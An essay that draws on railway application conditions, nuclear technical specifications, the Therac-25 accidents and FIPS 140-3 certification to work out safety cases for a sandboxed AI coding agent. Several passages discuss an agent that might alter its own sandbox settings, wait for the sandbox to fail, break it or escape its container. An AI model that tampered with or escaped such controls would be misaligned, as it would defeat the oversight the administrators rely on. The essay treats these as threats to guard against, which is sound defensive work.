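An axle counter has a sensor at each end of a section of track. It counts the axles that enter and leave, and reports the section as free only when the two counts agree. The interlocking, which prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes, allows another train in only after it receives this report.

TÜV SÜD's *Inspection Certificate* (2023) covers one such system, the UniAC2, made by voestalpine Signaling Poland. The assessors examined a numbered version as a generic application, using the 2018 edition of EN 50129 and four related standards. voestalpine's product page, *UniAC2 axle counter*, lists a supply range of 18 to 72 volts and a temperature range of −40 to +85 °C.

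Suppose the supplier's safety case turns limits like these into safety-related application conditions, the railway term for conditions of use. An installer feeds a module from a 24-volt supply, but the cable is so long that only 17 volts arrive. The counter may work on the day of the test, but the supplier's evidence doesn't cover it at that voltage. The installer can meet the condition by fitting a thicker cable and recording the new voltage. Otherwise the installer has to justify departing from the condition, for instance with the supplier's own tests at 17 volts, and the assessor of the installation has to agree.

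Installers can't meet every condition themselves. Transport for NSW's *Product Type Approval Certificate* (2020) approves a Siemens axle counter for wheels at least 300 millimetres in size and 115 millimetres wide, limits taken from Siemens's document of application conditions. An installer can't stop a maintenance crew from later putting a trolley with smaller wheels on the track, so the installer has to pass this condition to the operator, who has to turn it into a rule about vehicles. The certificate doesn't authorise installation, because each deployment needs a separate approval.

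Other conditions govern what staff do. After a miscount, staff can reset a counter to zero, but if they do this with a train in the section, the occupied track will appear to be free. The Australian Rail Track Corporation (ARTC)'s *Certificate No. NESA-S081* (2022) therefore allows a counter made by the Austrian company Frauscher to be used only with approved reset procedures. The certificate also requires compliance with ARTC's standards. One of these, *Frauscher Axle Counter Systems* (2021), gives minimum requirements for design, installation, testing and maintenance. A technician can follow that standard without reading the supplier's safety case, provided somebody at ARTC has checked that the standard covers all the supplier's conditions.

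The agent's conditions would fall to different people too:

| Kind of condition | Axle counter | Coding agent | Who can meet it for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Voltage at the module stays within range | The host runs a named kernel version | Administrator |
| Configuration | Only approved components | The container uses its automatic settings | Administrator |
| Use | No vehicles with undersized wheels | Users add no settings file of their own | Users and their managers |
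| Maintenance | Staff follow the maintenance rules | Somebody repeats the network test after each update | Administrator |

Independent assessors attach the same reservation to their conclusions. In *Safety Assessment Report for the STM-DK Generic Application version 03.00.13* (2021), Lyngby and Johansen, of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, assessed a signalling system for the Danish rail network. They saw "nothing that speaks against approving" it for use in specific applications, provided each application fulfils the rules and conditions in the generic safety case.

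### How the Irish regulator uses the levels

Ireland's Commission for Railway Regulation (CRR) uses the three levels in its template for applicants, O'Sullivan's *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case* (2021). An applicant may submit an application-specific safety case, with or without supporting generic cases, or a generic application case for use in later projects. Only the application-specific case can support authorisation, so an Irish railway could not put an axle counter into service on the basis of a generic case alone, even a faultless one.

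Applicants must account for every application condition in the supporting cases. They either show that the project has fulfilled it or carry it forward into the project's own list. Let *R* be the set of conditions received from the supporting cases, *F* the ones the project has fulfilled, and *N* any new ones that the project's own analysis adds. The list handed on is then:

*E* = (*R* − *F*) ∪ *N*

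A condition stays on the list until somebody has shown that it is fulfilled. The rule has no separate category for departures, so an applicant who can't meet a condition or usefully pass it on would have to get the supplier to revise it or persuade the CRR that another measure achieves the same result.

Several smaller rules in the checklist make gaps harder to hide. Applicants must keep the heading of any section that doesn't apply and explain why. If they cite their safety plan instead of repeating it, they must cite what has been achieved, not what is planned. They must also provide evidence that the equipment behaves acceptably at the limits of its environment and degrades safely beyond them. Equivalent evidence for a coding agent would show what it does when its sandbox fails to start. Even at the third level, the safety case's conclusion is still "subject to fulfilment of the specified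 Application Conditions", so the operator has to keep those conditions true for as long as the equipment is in service.

O'Sullivan's later guideline, *Guidance on Application for Authorisation and Application for Acceptance* (2023), describes separate acceptances under Irish law for starting construction, testing on the working railway, entering service conditionally and entering service fully. Applicants need an application-specific case for each. Whoever proposes a later change decides whether it needs a new acceptance, and must consider the combined effect of smaller changes since the last acceptance. That rule would suit a sandbox whose administrators add one exception at a time. CRR's *Guidelines* page now lists guidance with this title as archived, so these documents show how a regulator can use the levels but may not reflect what Irish applicants must submit today.

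### The 2026 edition

CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, approved a new edition of EN 50129 in April 2026. Its member countries have until 31 May 2027 to adopt it and until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards. BSI's list of significant changes includes new material on safety qualification tests, safety-related tools and cybersecurity, but nothing on the three levels or the application conditions. The new edition's headings on generic and specific safety cases, and on dependencies between them, match those of the 2018 edition, which the Slovenian standards institute adopted (SIST, 2019). The 2018 edition had added guidance on specific application safety cases. ÚNMS SR's *STN EN 50129* (2026), the Slovak version of the new edition, contains a clause on managing application conditions and an example template for recording them.

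The new edition also notes that a partly modified system may no longer comply with any single edition. The modified part then follows the current edition and the rest follows the previous one. Similarly, Transport for NSW's *Axle Counter System Type Approval Certificate* (2025) approves newer versions of several Frauscher components. Railways may keep using the old versions as spares in systems originally built with them, under the conditions of the earlier approval. Two installations of the same counter can therefore have different conditions, and a maintainer has to know which apply.

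The standard acknowledges that cyberattacks can affect safety but leaves the detailed requirements to other standards. This limits how far the railway method carries over to agents. An agent that can edit its own sandbox settings can undo a condition that the administrator had met, whereas a hazard such as cold weather isn't adversarial. The safety case for an agent therefore has to show both that somebody set its conditions correctly and that the agent can't alter them.

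### Long lists, vague wording and missing owners

Railways increasingly assemble signalling from modules made by different suppliers. In *Safety-related Application Conditions* (2012), Bitsch and Gough treat application conditions as a way to draw clear safety boundaries between those modules, and describe how the signalling company Thales handles the difficulties they bring. Each supplier adds a list of conditions, and the system builder has to find evidence that every one is met. Suppliers also have some incentive to add conditions, since each one moves work to the customer. Very strict conditions can make a product hard to use, and important conditions are easy to miss in a very long list.

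A vague condition can be worse than a missing one, because both sides may believe they have dealt with the hazard. If a supplier asks for "adequate ventilation", an installer can cut two slots in a cabinet and mark the condition as fulfilled, and the equipment can still overheat. The Siemens wheel limits are much better because anyone with a measuring tool can check them. For an agent, "use a secure sandbox" is as vague as "adequate ventilation", whereas an administrator can test that "connections to any outside address fail from inside the container".

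Configuration is hard to check even when the condition of use is clear. An interlocking combines general-purpose software with data describing one track layout, and the supplier's generic case can't show that this data is right. Automatic checks may confirm only that the computer can run the data, and testers can't simulate every exceptional combination of events. Some installations of Solid State Interlocking, an early computer-based design used in Britain, have put the railway into an unsafe state because of these gaps in checking. Similarly, administrators who check only that a sandbox's settings file loads without errors learn little about what it permits.

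Even a clear condition needs someone responsible for meeting it. EN 50129 mostly specifies what evidence a project must present and leaves the companies to agree on who does the work. *System Safety for Complex Projects* (Zerkani, 2023) describes how Crossrail, which built London's Elizabeth line, handled this across many contractors. They all recorded hazards in a shared database. If a contractor transferred a hazard or a safety measure to another, the database linked the two records, and the contractor that accepted it had to supply the evidence. Where design could not fully control a hazard, a review panel managed the transfer of the remaining measures to the future operators and maintainers.

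The new owner must be able to do the work as well as accept it. Crossrail held workshops to test whether maintainers could look after the railway with the access, staff and working hours they would have, and found several problems affecting safety. Zerkani is giving the project's own account, but openly reports that identifying and managing hazards took months and in some cases years, and that agreeing the safety requirements and transfers took months more. In hindsight, Zerkani thinks Crossrail could have provided more structure for identifying the hazards of a generic station, and had each contractor add those particular to its own. EN 50129 makes the same split between generic and specific for equipment.

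Accepting another country's assessment also saves less than promised because assessments differ in thoroughness. The EU rail agency's *Clarification note on safe integration* (ERA, 2022) reports that organisations demonstrate safe integration in different ways and with different levels of completeness. Member states therefore have trouble recognising one another's results.

Suppliers can prevent some of these problems by writing the conditions while they are still designing the product. An engineer who notices at that stage that a device needs a cooled cabinet may be able to redesign the device and remove the condition. For those that remain, a short record can deal with both wording and ownership. One for the coding agent might read:

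- Condition: Programs inside the container cannot open outbound connections.
- Reason: The claim that shell commands cannot send data out depends on it.
- Owner: The laptop administrator, who has accepted it in writing.
- Evidence: A failed connection attempt from inside the container, repeated after every update.
- If not met: Nobody starts the agent, and the administrator stops any session already running.

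Suppliers can easily leave out the last line because they tend to think more about how the product should be installed than about what happens if a condition fails. Nuclear operators also set a time limit for acting on such a failure.

### Parts built against assumed requirements

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has a related arrangement. A supplier may develop a "safety element out of context", such as a microcontroller, before any car maker has chosen it for a particular vehicle. The supplier assumes what safety requirements the vehicle will place on the part and what the rest of the vehicle will do, then designs the part to suit. The car maker must later confirm that these assumptions hold for the actual vehicle. If one is wrong, engineers assess the effect and may have to change the part or the vehicle.

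A railway supplier's application conditions mainly concern how others install and use the product. An automotive supplier must also record its assumptions about what the part needs to achieve. For example, a supplier might assume that a steering system must receive fault reports within 10 milliseconds, and build a chip that reports faults in 8. If the car maker's analysis shows that the steering system needs the reports within 5 milliseconds, the chip is unsuitable, even though it works as designed and the car maker has followed every installation instruction.

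An agent's developer can make the same kind of mistake. A developer who assumes that customers mainly need protection from accidental deletion might build a sandbox that restricts where the agent can write but lets it read the whole disk and use the network. A law firm could install this sandbox as instructed and still expose its clients' files. To catch the mismatch, the firm would have to compare its own safety requirements with the ones the developer assumed, so the developer needs to publish those alongside the conditions of use.

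## Nuclear plants: site limits and required action when a condition fails

A condition of use does little good unless someone has decided what should happen when it fails. For each important condition, a US reactor licence specifies how often the operator must test it, what the operator must do if it fails, and how many hours the plant may keep running in the meantime. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which issues the licences, also reviews a reactor's conditions when a company chooses a site and when it later alters the plant.

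### A design approved before there is a site

Under Part 52 of its regulations, the NRC can certify a standard reactor design before anyone has chosen where to build it, so the designer has to assume what the site will be like. For Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, the *AP1000 Design Control Document* lists these assumptions as "site parameters". They include:

| Site parameter | Value the design assumes |
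|---|---|
| Earthquake | Peak ground acceleration of no more than 0.30 g (30% of gravity) |
| Flood | Water no higher than the plant's design ground level |
| Air temperature | −40 to 115 °F (−40 to 46 °C), ignoring peaks shorter than two hours |
| Wet-bulb temperature | No more than 86.1 °F (30.1 °C) |

The wet-bulb temperature is the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. Less water evaporates in humid air, so the reading is higher and a plant that cools itself by evaporation has more trouble getting rid of heat.

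A single number is not always enough to define a site limit. An earthquake's peak acceleration may be within the limit while its shaking at one frequency is too strong for some equipment, so applicants must compare the shaking across the whole range of frequencies with the design's curve. The wind limit is 145 miles per hour, but it is 130 in a more exposed category of terrain.

Westinghouse chose its figures for how the air would disperse a radioactive release so that they would cover 70 to 80 percent of US sites. If a site falls outside the assumptions, the *AP1000 Design Control Document* requires the applicant to show that the design is still adequate there.

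The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, which covers two proposed Texas reactors of another certified design, makes this comparison in a table. The table lists each design value beside the site's value and marks whether the site's value is "bounded". Snow load is bounded, but rainfall is not, because the site could receive 50.3 centimetres in an hour and the design value is 49.3. The applicant needs a further argument for each value that is not bounded.

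### Where Turkey Point exceeded the limits

Florida's utility wanted to build two AP1000s at Turkey Point, on the coast south of Miami, where the air is very humid. Florida Power & Light's *Departures and Exemption Requests* describes several ways in which the site fell outside the design's assumptions:

| Parameter | Design | Site | Utility's finding | NRC procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest wet-bulb temperature, safety systems | 86.1 °F | 87.4 °F | No change to equipment | Exemption |
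| Highest wet-bulb temperature, normal operation | 80.1 °F | 81.5 °F | Larger chillers | No prior approval |
| Wind | 145 mph | 150 mph | Other loads already determine how strong the walls must be | Prior approval |
| Distance to the site boundary | 0.5 miles | 0.27 miles at the nearest point | Air disperses a release well enough | No prior approval |

To get the exemption, the utility had to repeat the calculations that depended on the wet-bulb temperature. It found that the highest pressure inside the containment building would not change, that cooling water would stay below 100 °F and that the control room would stay below 75 °F. It also had to show that its reasons for the exemption outweighed any safety lost by making the plant less standard. The NRC licensed both reactors in 2018.

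One change needed an exemption, even though it required no new equipment, because the 86.1 °F limit is in Tier 1 of the design document, the part that the certification protects most strictly. The other change needed no prior approval, even though it required larger chillers. The advantage of this seemingly bureaucratic procedure is that the NRC and Westinghouse decided how strictly to protect each number before a particular applicant had a reason to argue that its own exceedance was unimportant.

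The half-mile boundary distance was a proxy for how much a release would thin out before reaching the public. The utility showed that the dispersion figures met the design's limit in every direction, even where the boundary was much closer than half a mile. The condition "runs on Linux" may similarly be a proxy for "the kernel can enforce the sandbox's file rules". If the safety case records the reason for the condition, an administrator can recognise both a harmless exception and a Linux machine whose kernel can't enforce those rules.

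In October 2026 the NRC applied this thinking to test results, finalising a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences use data from government demonstration reactors. Applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards between the demonstration reactor and their own that could affect safety (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test*, 2026). A developer who tests an agent on Linux and cites the results for macOS needs a similar list of differences.

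### From the safety analysis to an operating limit

An operating plant's licence includes technical specifications, which turn parts of the safety analysis into operating rules. eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, describes several kinds of limit. A safety limit protects a barrier that holds in radioactive material. If the plant exceeds one, the operator must shut the reactor down and may not restart it without the NRC's permission. Automatic protective devices are therefore set to act before the plant reaches a safety limit.

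A limiting condition for operation is the lowest level of equipment performance that safe operation requires. If the plant doesn't meet one, the operator must shut down or follow a remedy that the specifications allow. The NRC requires a limiting condition for anything that meets at least one of four criteria:

- It is an instrument that detects serious deterioration of the reactor's cooling-water boundary.
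- It is a starting condition that the analysis of an accident assumes.
- It is equipment that the analysis relies on to limit an accident.
- Operating experience or a risk calculation has shown that it matters to public safety.

The second criterion connects the safety analysis to the running plant most directly. In an example from the NRC, the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the specifications set the same figure as a limit and operators have to watch the pressure. Someone writing an agent's safety case could likewise write an operating rule for each assumption that could stop being true after release.

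### The emergency generators

A reactor needs electricity for the pumps that cool it, even after it has shut down. The power normally comes from the grid, and diesel generators start if the grid fails. NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2005) for Westinghouse plants treats this supply in one entry. The main parts that apply to a failed generator are:

- **Condition:** Two separate grid connections and two diesel generators are operable.
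- **Modes:** The condition applies during power operation, start-up, hot standby and hot shutdown. A separate entry, which requires fewer power sources, covers cold shutdown and refuelling.
- **Surveillance:** At least every 31 days, the operator starts each generator, checks its voltage and frequency, and runs it under load for at least an hour.
- **Required action:** If one generator is inoperable, the operator checks the grid connections within 1 hour and every 8 hours after that. Within 24 hours, the operator must either establish that the other generator doesn't have the same fault or start it to show that it works. If equipment that depends on the failed generator has a counterpart that is also out of service, the operator has 4 hours before treating both as inoperable.
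- **Completion time:** The operator restores the generator within 72 hours.
- **Shutdown:** If a deadline passes, the plant must be in hot standby within 6 hours and in cold shutdown within 36.

Suppose a generator fails its monthly test at 8 a.m. on Monday. The operator has until 9 a.m. to check the grid connections, until 8 a.m. on Tuesday to rule out a shared fault, and until 8 a.m. on Thursday to repair the generator. If the repair isn't finished by then, the reactor must be in hot standby by 2 p.m. that day and in cold shutdown by 8 p.m. on Friday. The specifications are a template, and a plant's licence may contain different times.

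A time limit starts when the generator goes out of service, even though the plant still has three of its four power sources. In a 1980 letter, the NRC explained that the limiting conditions preserve the "single failure criterion". The safety analysis relies on the plant being able to cope with an accident even if one safety component then fails. With one generator already out of service, a fault in the other could leave the plant with no emergency power. The specifications allow 72 hours because the remaining sources can carry the load, repairs take time, and an accident in those three days is unlikely.

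The allowance shrinks as the plant loses more of its sources:

| Sources out of service | Time allowed to restore one |
|---|---|
| One grid connection, or one generator | 72 hours |
| Both grid connections | 24 hours |
| One grid connection and one generator | 12 hours |
| Both generators | 2 hours |
| Three or more sources | None: the operator must begin preparing to shut down within an hour |

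General rules cover cases that the individual entries leave open. A routine test may be late by up to a quarter of its interval, so a 31-day test can wait almost 39 days. Equipment that fails its test counts as inoperable immediately, even if the operator disputes that the result matters. A default shutdown rule applies when an entry provides no action for the plant's situation, so the specifications do not have to list every combination of failures. Under this rule, the operator has an hour to begin preparing for shutdown, and the plant must be in hot standby within 7 hours and cold shutdown within 37.

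### Changes the operator may make alone

Plants also change through repairs, new equipment and new procedures. eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* sets out which changes need a licence amendment, including any change to the technical specifications. *Turkey Point Nuclear Plant in Hot Water*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes how the owner of the site's existing reactors asked to raise their cooling-water limit from 100 °F to 104 °F. The NRC had earlier let the reactors run at 15% higher power, which put more waste heat into the canals that cool them. A change to one part of a plant can therefore use up the safety margin in another.

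If the specifications stay the same, the operator checks the change against eight criteria and needs the NRC's approval if the change meets any of them. The table groups the criteria and gives an invented example for each group.

| The change would… | Example |
|---|---|
| More than minimally increase how often an analysed accident happens, or how likely safety equipment is to malfunction | Staff now start a generator by hand instead of relying on an automatic start |
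| More than minimally increase the consequences of such an accident or malfunction | A new valve closes more slowly and lets more radioactive steam escape |
| Make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result | One computer now controls two pumps, so one fault can stop both |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | The fuel's metal casing may now get hotter |
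| Depart from the method that the safety analysis used | The operator uses a new computer model that the NRC hasn't approved for the purpose |

An operator must get the NRC's approval for a change that could cause a new type of accident, even if the change makes an existing type rarer and the plant safer overall. For each change that doesn't need approval, the operator keeps a written evaluation explaining why, and sends the NRC summaries at least every 24 months.

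The criterion about methods prevents an operator from crediting a plant change with an improvement that came from a new method of analysis. If an operator replaces a pump and the computer model at the same time, a better result may come entirely from the model. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule from July 2026, restates the staff's earlier solution, which was to analyse the plant before and after the change with the same valid method. Likewise, anyone who changes an agent's sandbox and its test suite together should run the new tests on the old sandbox too.

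The NRC adopted the present criteria in a 1999 rule (Federal Register, 1999), after operators had applied the previous ones inconsistently. The word "minimal" still leaves room for judgement and, unlike the Irish railway guidance, the rule has no explicit instruction to add up the effects of many small changes. Under the July 2026 proposal, operators could use calculated risks of core damage and of a large early release to show that an increase in accident frequency or equipment malfunction is minimal. They would still have to preserve safety margins and layers of defence. They could also adopt new analysis methods without separate approval if the NRC had approved their process for checking such methods.

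### What carries over to an agent

An agent's operator can copy the structure of the generator entry: a named condition, a test repeated at a set interval, a required action and a deadline. The railway-style record for the container's closed network already has most of these, but no deadline. The search for a shared fault is also worth copying. When an update breaks the sandbox on one laptop, the administrator needs to know whether it has also broken the sandbox on the others. A general rule that the agent stops in any situation without an entry would cover failures nobody anticipated.

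The nuclear deadlines depend on accidents being rare, and an agent may create many more opportunities for harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant loses its grid supply once in 20 years. The chance of this happening in any given 72 hours is about 1 in 2,400. Suppose also that a coding agent issues 200 commands an hour, and that one in 10,000 would cause serious damage without a sandbox. In 72 hours without a sandbox, the agent would issue 14,400 commands, of which one or two would be damaging on average. To keep the risk near 1 in 2,400, the operator would have to stop the agent after about four commands, or a little over a minute. This calculation assumes that the damage is accidental, but an agent that was trying to cause harm could wait for the sandbox to fail, or break it.

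Test intervals also depend on failure rates. If standby equipment fails at random at a low rate λ and staff test it at intervals of τ, it is broken without anyone knowing for roughly λτ/2 of the time. A generator that fails once in five years and is tested every 31 days would be in that state a little under 1% of the time. Engineers can estimate λ for generators from long records of similar machines. A sandbox is more likely to fail when somebody changes its settings or updates the operating system, so a monthly test could miss a failure for weeks. Testing the sandbox at the start of each session and after every change makes more sense.

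Long records are also less useful when what they describe keeps changing. The NRC acknowledges that new reactor designs often lack extensive experimental data when they first need a licence. That problem is milder because a reactor's design stays much the same while its operators collect the data. An agent's model and platform may change every week, so last month's failure rate may be a poor guide to this month's version.

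The change test also depends on the operator knowing about a change before it happens. A company that uses a model on a supplier's servers may not control when the supplier updates it, and laptops can install updates overnight. The company would need to keep versions fixed where it can, record them at the start of each session, and treat an unfamiliar version as a failed condition until someone repeats the tests.

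Even then, a new model would be hard to assess under the nuclear criteria, because nobody could confidently rule out a malfunction with a new result, so a strict reading would require a review of every model update. Claims about isolation would need less work than claims about behaviour, since a container's network stays closed whichever model issues the commands. But a new model might be better at breaking out of containers, so the company would still have to repeat its escape tests.

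## Therac-25 and cryptographic modules: software moved to a new platform

The nuclear rules for changes help only if somebody notices a change. A company can easily overlook one when it moves working software to a new machine, because the code looks the same. The makers of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, reused software from earlier models. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine is known to have massively overdosed six patients, some of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from public documents. *Medical Devices* (Leveson) notes that information about how the software was developed is incomplete because nobody officially investigated the accidents.

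### A fault that only blew fuses

Before the Therac-25, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-6 and Therac-20 with a French company. Both machines could work without their computers, which added convenience. The Therac-20 also had hardware interlocks, independent circuits and mechanical devices that stop the beam if the machine is in a dangerous state. For the Therac-25, AECL moved many of these checks into software and left out some of the hardware. The programmers started from the Therac-6 software and used some routines from the Therac-20.

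The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each kind of treatment. One of the fatal faults worked like this:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and finished filling in the screen. The software began setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds.
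2. The operator noticed the mistake and changed the "x" to "e" for electrons before the eight seconds were up.
3. The software looked for corrections only while it set the first magnet, so it missed this one and kept the beam at X-ray strength.
4. A different routine did read the corrected entry, and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The beam fired at X-ray strength with no target in the way.

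At a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, a patient who should have received 180 rads (a unit of radiation dose) received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 in under a second. The fault depended on typing speed, so experienced operators were more likely to trigger it.

The Therac-20 had the same fault. At a teaching centre in Chicago, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week, and then worked normally for months. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, the centre's physicist experimented with the students' odd ways of entering data and found that certain edits triggered the same error. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the fault was a nuisance but hurt no patients.

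The older machine's safety record was poor evidence of how safe its software was, because the interlocks could stop a dangerous beam before it injured anyone. Let *f* be the chance that the software sets up a dangerous beam during a treatment, and *q* the chance that the interlocks fail to stop it. The chance of an overdose is *f* × *q*. Suppose, for illustration, that both are 1 in 10,000. The old machine would give an overdose in one treatment in 100 million, and a hospital could use it for decades without an accident. Without the interlocks, *q* is 1, and the same software would give an overdose in one treatment in 10,000. The old machine's injury record measures *f* × *q*, but anyone removing the interlocks needs to know *f*. The blown fuses were better evidence of *f* than the absence of injuries. For the same reason, a company that plans to run a coding agent outside its sandbox should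 count the harmful commands that the sandbox blocked.

AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained. It also assumed that computers make errors because of faulty hardware or random electrical disturbances, and that software doesn't wear out. The last assumption is true but irrelevant to a fault that was in the program from the start. The analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the number. *The Therac-25 Incidents* describes the same omission and adds that AECL confused reliability with safety. The software had worked correctly tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone.

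The assumption also misdirected the repairs. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position. It modified the machines and claimed they were at least five orders of magnitude safer. The hospital in Yakima, Washington, had its machine modified that September, and Leveson and Turner report that a patient there received an overdose in December. AECL eventually had to add independent hardware protection, including a circuit that could shut off the beam without the software.

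According to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents come not from coding errors like these but from errors in the software's requirements, such as a condition in the environment that nobody provided for. Moving software to a new platform can easily create requirements errors, even if the code has no bugs.

### The tested environment on a cryptographic certificate

The US and Canadian governments have a formal rule about moving cryptographic software to a new platform. A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data and generates keys, and it may be a chip or a software library. Federal agencies that need encryption must use modules validated under FIPS 140, a US standard now in its third version, FIPS 140-3. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the validation programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. An independent laboratory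 tests each module, and the programme reviews the results before issuing a certificate.

A software module's certificate lists the version the laboratory tested and the operational environment, meaning the operating system and hardware used for the tests. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* treats this entry as the benchmark for a compliant configuration.

The environment matters partly because keys depend on random numbers, which a module may collect from the operating system or the processor. If a new machine supplies too little randomness, the module can encrypt and decrypt correctly while producing keys that an attacker can guess. NIST therefore certifies sources of randomness separately, each for particular operating environments. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* includes an April 2026 recommendation that laboratories evaluate physical sources of randomness under several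 operating conditions, which becomes a requirement after 31 December.

A vendor that wants to support another environment can pay a laboratory to repeat the algorithm tests and a full set of regression tests there, and have any source of randomness validated for that environment. The programme then adds the environment to the certificate and gives it the same assurance as the original.

The other option is to affirm, without retesting, that the module works in the new environment. The vendor may do this for a software module at Level 1, the lowest of the standard's four security levels, if the source code needs no changes and the operating system is compatible with a tested one. The vendor then lists the environment in the module's security policy, a public document describing how to use the module, and takes full responsibility for the claim. Users may also affirm an environment, but they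 may not modify the module.

An affirmed module still counts as compliant, but the programme "makes no statement as to the correct operation of the module" in that environment. It also makes no statement about the strength of the keys, and the security policy must include a similar disclaimer. An agency can therefore comply by using a module that nobody has tested on its kind of machine. wolfSSL, which sells validated modules, accepts that affirmation may be enough for some users but argues that relying on it could damage trust in the programme. wolfSSL has a commercial interest in customers paying for tested environments, but the programme's own disclaimer supports its argument.

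Compatibility is also a fairly loose test. The manual suggests that operating systems in the same "family" might qualify. A test of computer compatibility could have missed the fatal difference between the Therac-20 and Therac-25, because both used the same make of minicomputer and the interlocks missing from the Therac-25 were outside the computer. FIPS 140-3 is better suited to cryptography, where the operating system and processor account for much of what can differ. For other software, the description of the environment also has to include whatever has been catching the software's mistakes.

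### Reading one certificate

Certificate 5581 in the database of NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) covers the Go Cryptographic Module, a library for programs written in Go. The certificate is active until 12 November 2031. It lists an overall security level of 1 and marks physical security as not applicable, since the module is only software.

The certificate also covers the module only in its "approved mode", which restricts it to approved services, and provides no assurance about the strength of keys loaded from outside the module. If a developer leaves the mode off, or imports a weak key from another program, the data may be poorly protected even on a tested operating system.

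Go programs can run on Linux, Windows and macOS, so a buyer has to compare each of its platforms with the certificate's tested configurations and with the affirmed ones in the security policy. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a Level 1 library had been tested on one version of Linux and one version of Windows, each on a named processor:

| Where the library runs | Who supports the claim that it works |
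|---|---|
| The tested Linux version and processor, in approved mode | The laboratory and the programme |
| The tested Linux version on a different general-purpose processor | The vendor or user, by affirmation |
| A compatible Linux version that the laboratory didn't test | The vendor or user, by affirmation |
| macOS, after the vendor changes the source code | Nobody, until a laboratory reviews the change and the programme accepts it |
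| The tested Windows version, with approved mode off | Nobody, because the validation doesn't cover this use |

A statement that the product "uses a validated module" could accompany all five rows, although only the first has a test behind it.

Vendors can't always change the list of affirmed environments when they want to. In Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026), the Go module's maintainers told users that the final stage of the programme's review of version 1.0.0 would be the last chance to change its affirmed environments. A customer who had not yet chosen an operating system would have had to guess which one they would use.

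### What happened to the older certificates

Certificates also expire. A normal FIPS 140-3 validation stays on the programme's Active list for five years, during which agencies may use the module in new and existing systems. Certificates still active under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, all moved to the Historical list after the same date, 21 September 2026. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) covers this change for buyers. Agencies may keep using the affected modules only in existing systems (NIST, *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* overview), and may still buy them for those systems (NIST, *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*).

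NIST's *Validated Modules* explains that when a module has historical status, its certificate and documents may no longer reflect current guidance, and it leaves agencies to assess the risk for their own use. The status doesn't mean that anyone has found a flaw. If the certificate is revoked, however, agencies may no longer use the module at all.

Some modules rely on functions in another module. When the underlying module's certificate reaches its end date, the dependent module also moves to the Historical list, whatever its own end date. The programme makes this change automatically, at least for dependencies between validated modules, whereas the avionics engineers had to trace such dependencies by hand.

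### Duties of the product and duties of its surroundings

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, treats the environment differently. Evaluators often start from a protection profile, a set of requirements for a category of product, such as operating systems or firewalls. The profile lists threats and assumptions and derives two sets of objectives from them. The product must achieve the "security objectives for the TOE" (target of evaluation, the product under test), and whoever installs and runs it must achieve the "security objectives for the operational environment". Evaluators test the product against the first set and assume the second is met.

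The US profile for general-purpose operating systems is a good example. sec-certs' *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems Version 4.3*, from a project that collects certification records, lists the profile as active since September 2022. The product's objectives include protecting stored data and communications. The environment has three:

- **Platform:** The operating system runs on trusted hardware.
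- **Proper user:** The user is not wilfully negligent or hostile, and follows the organisation's security policy.
- **Proper administrator:** The administrator is not careless, wilfully negligent or hostile, and also follows that policy.

Each of these corresponds to an assumption in the profile, so a reader can see which assumptions someone outside the product must make true. If an attacker tampers with a laptop's hardware, the operating system may fail to protect its files. That failure would not contradict the evaluation, because the evaluators never claimed that the system would withstand such tampering.

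The second objective would be awkward in a safety case for an agent. A coding agent often runs with its user's permissions, while a control argument assumes that the agent may be trying to cause harm. The profile covers attacks from a compromised program, and an agent is a program. But the operating system is working correctly when it lets an agent delete files that its user is allowed to delete. Someone citing the evaluation as evidence of isolation would have to show that it covers an untrustworthy program using a trusted person's permissions.

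Objectives can also move from the environment's list to the product's. A profile from the EURO-MILS Consortium's *Multiple Independent Levels of Security* (2016) covers an operating system but no hardware. A vendor that wants to certify the hardware as well can include it in the evaluated product and turn suitable objectives for the environment into objectives for the product. The vendor then has to provide evidence for objectives it could previously leave to customers.

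### Choosing between the validated version and the repaired one

Tying evidence to an exact version makes repairs difficult. If an agency installs a security patch for its operating system, the patched system differs slightly from the one the laboratory tested. For a Level 1 software module, the vendor or user can normally affirm that the patched system is compatible, though the programme then makes no statement about the result. The porting rule for firmware modules, which are built into devices, is stricter because it requires the operating system to keep the same version or revision number. A patch that changes the number can therefore take a device outside the rule.

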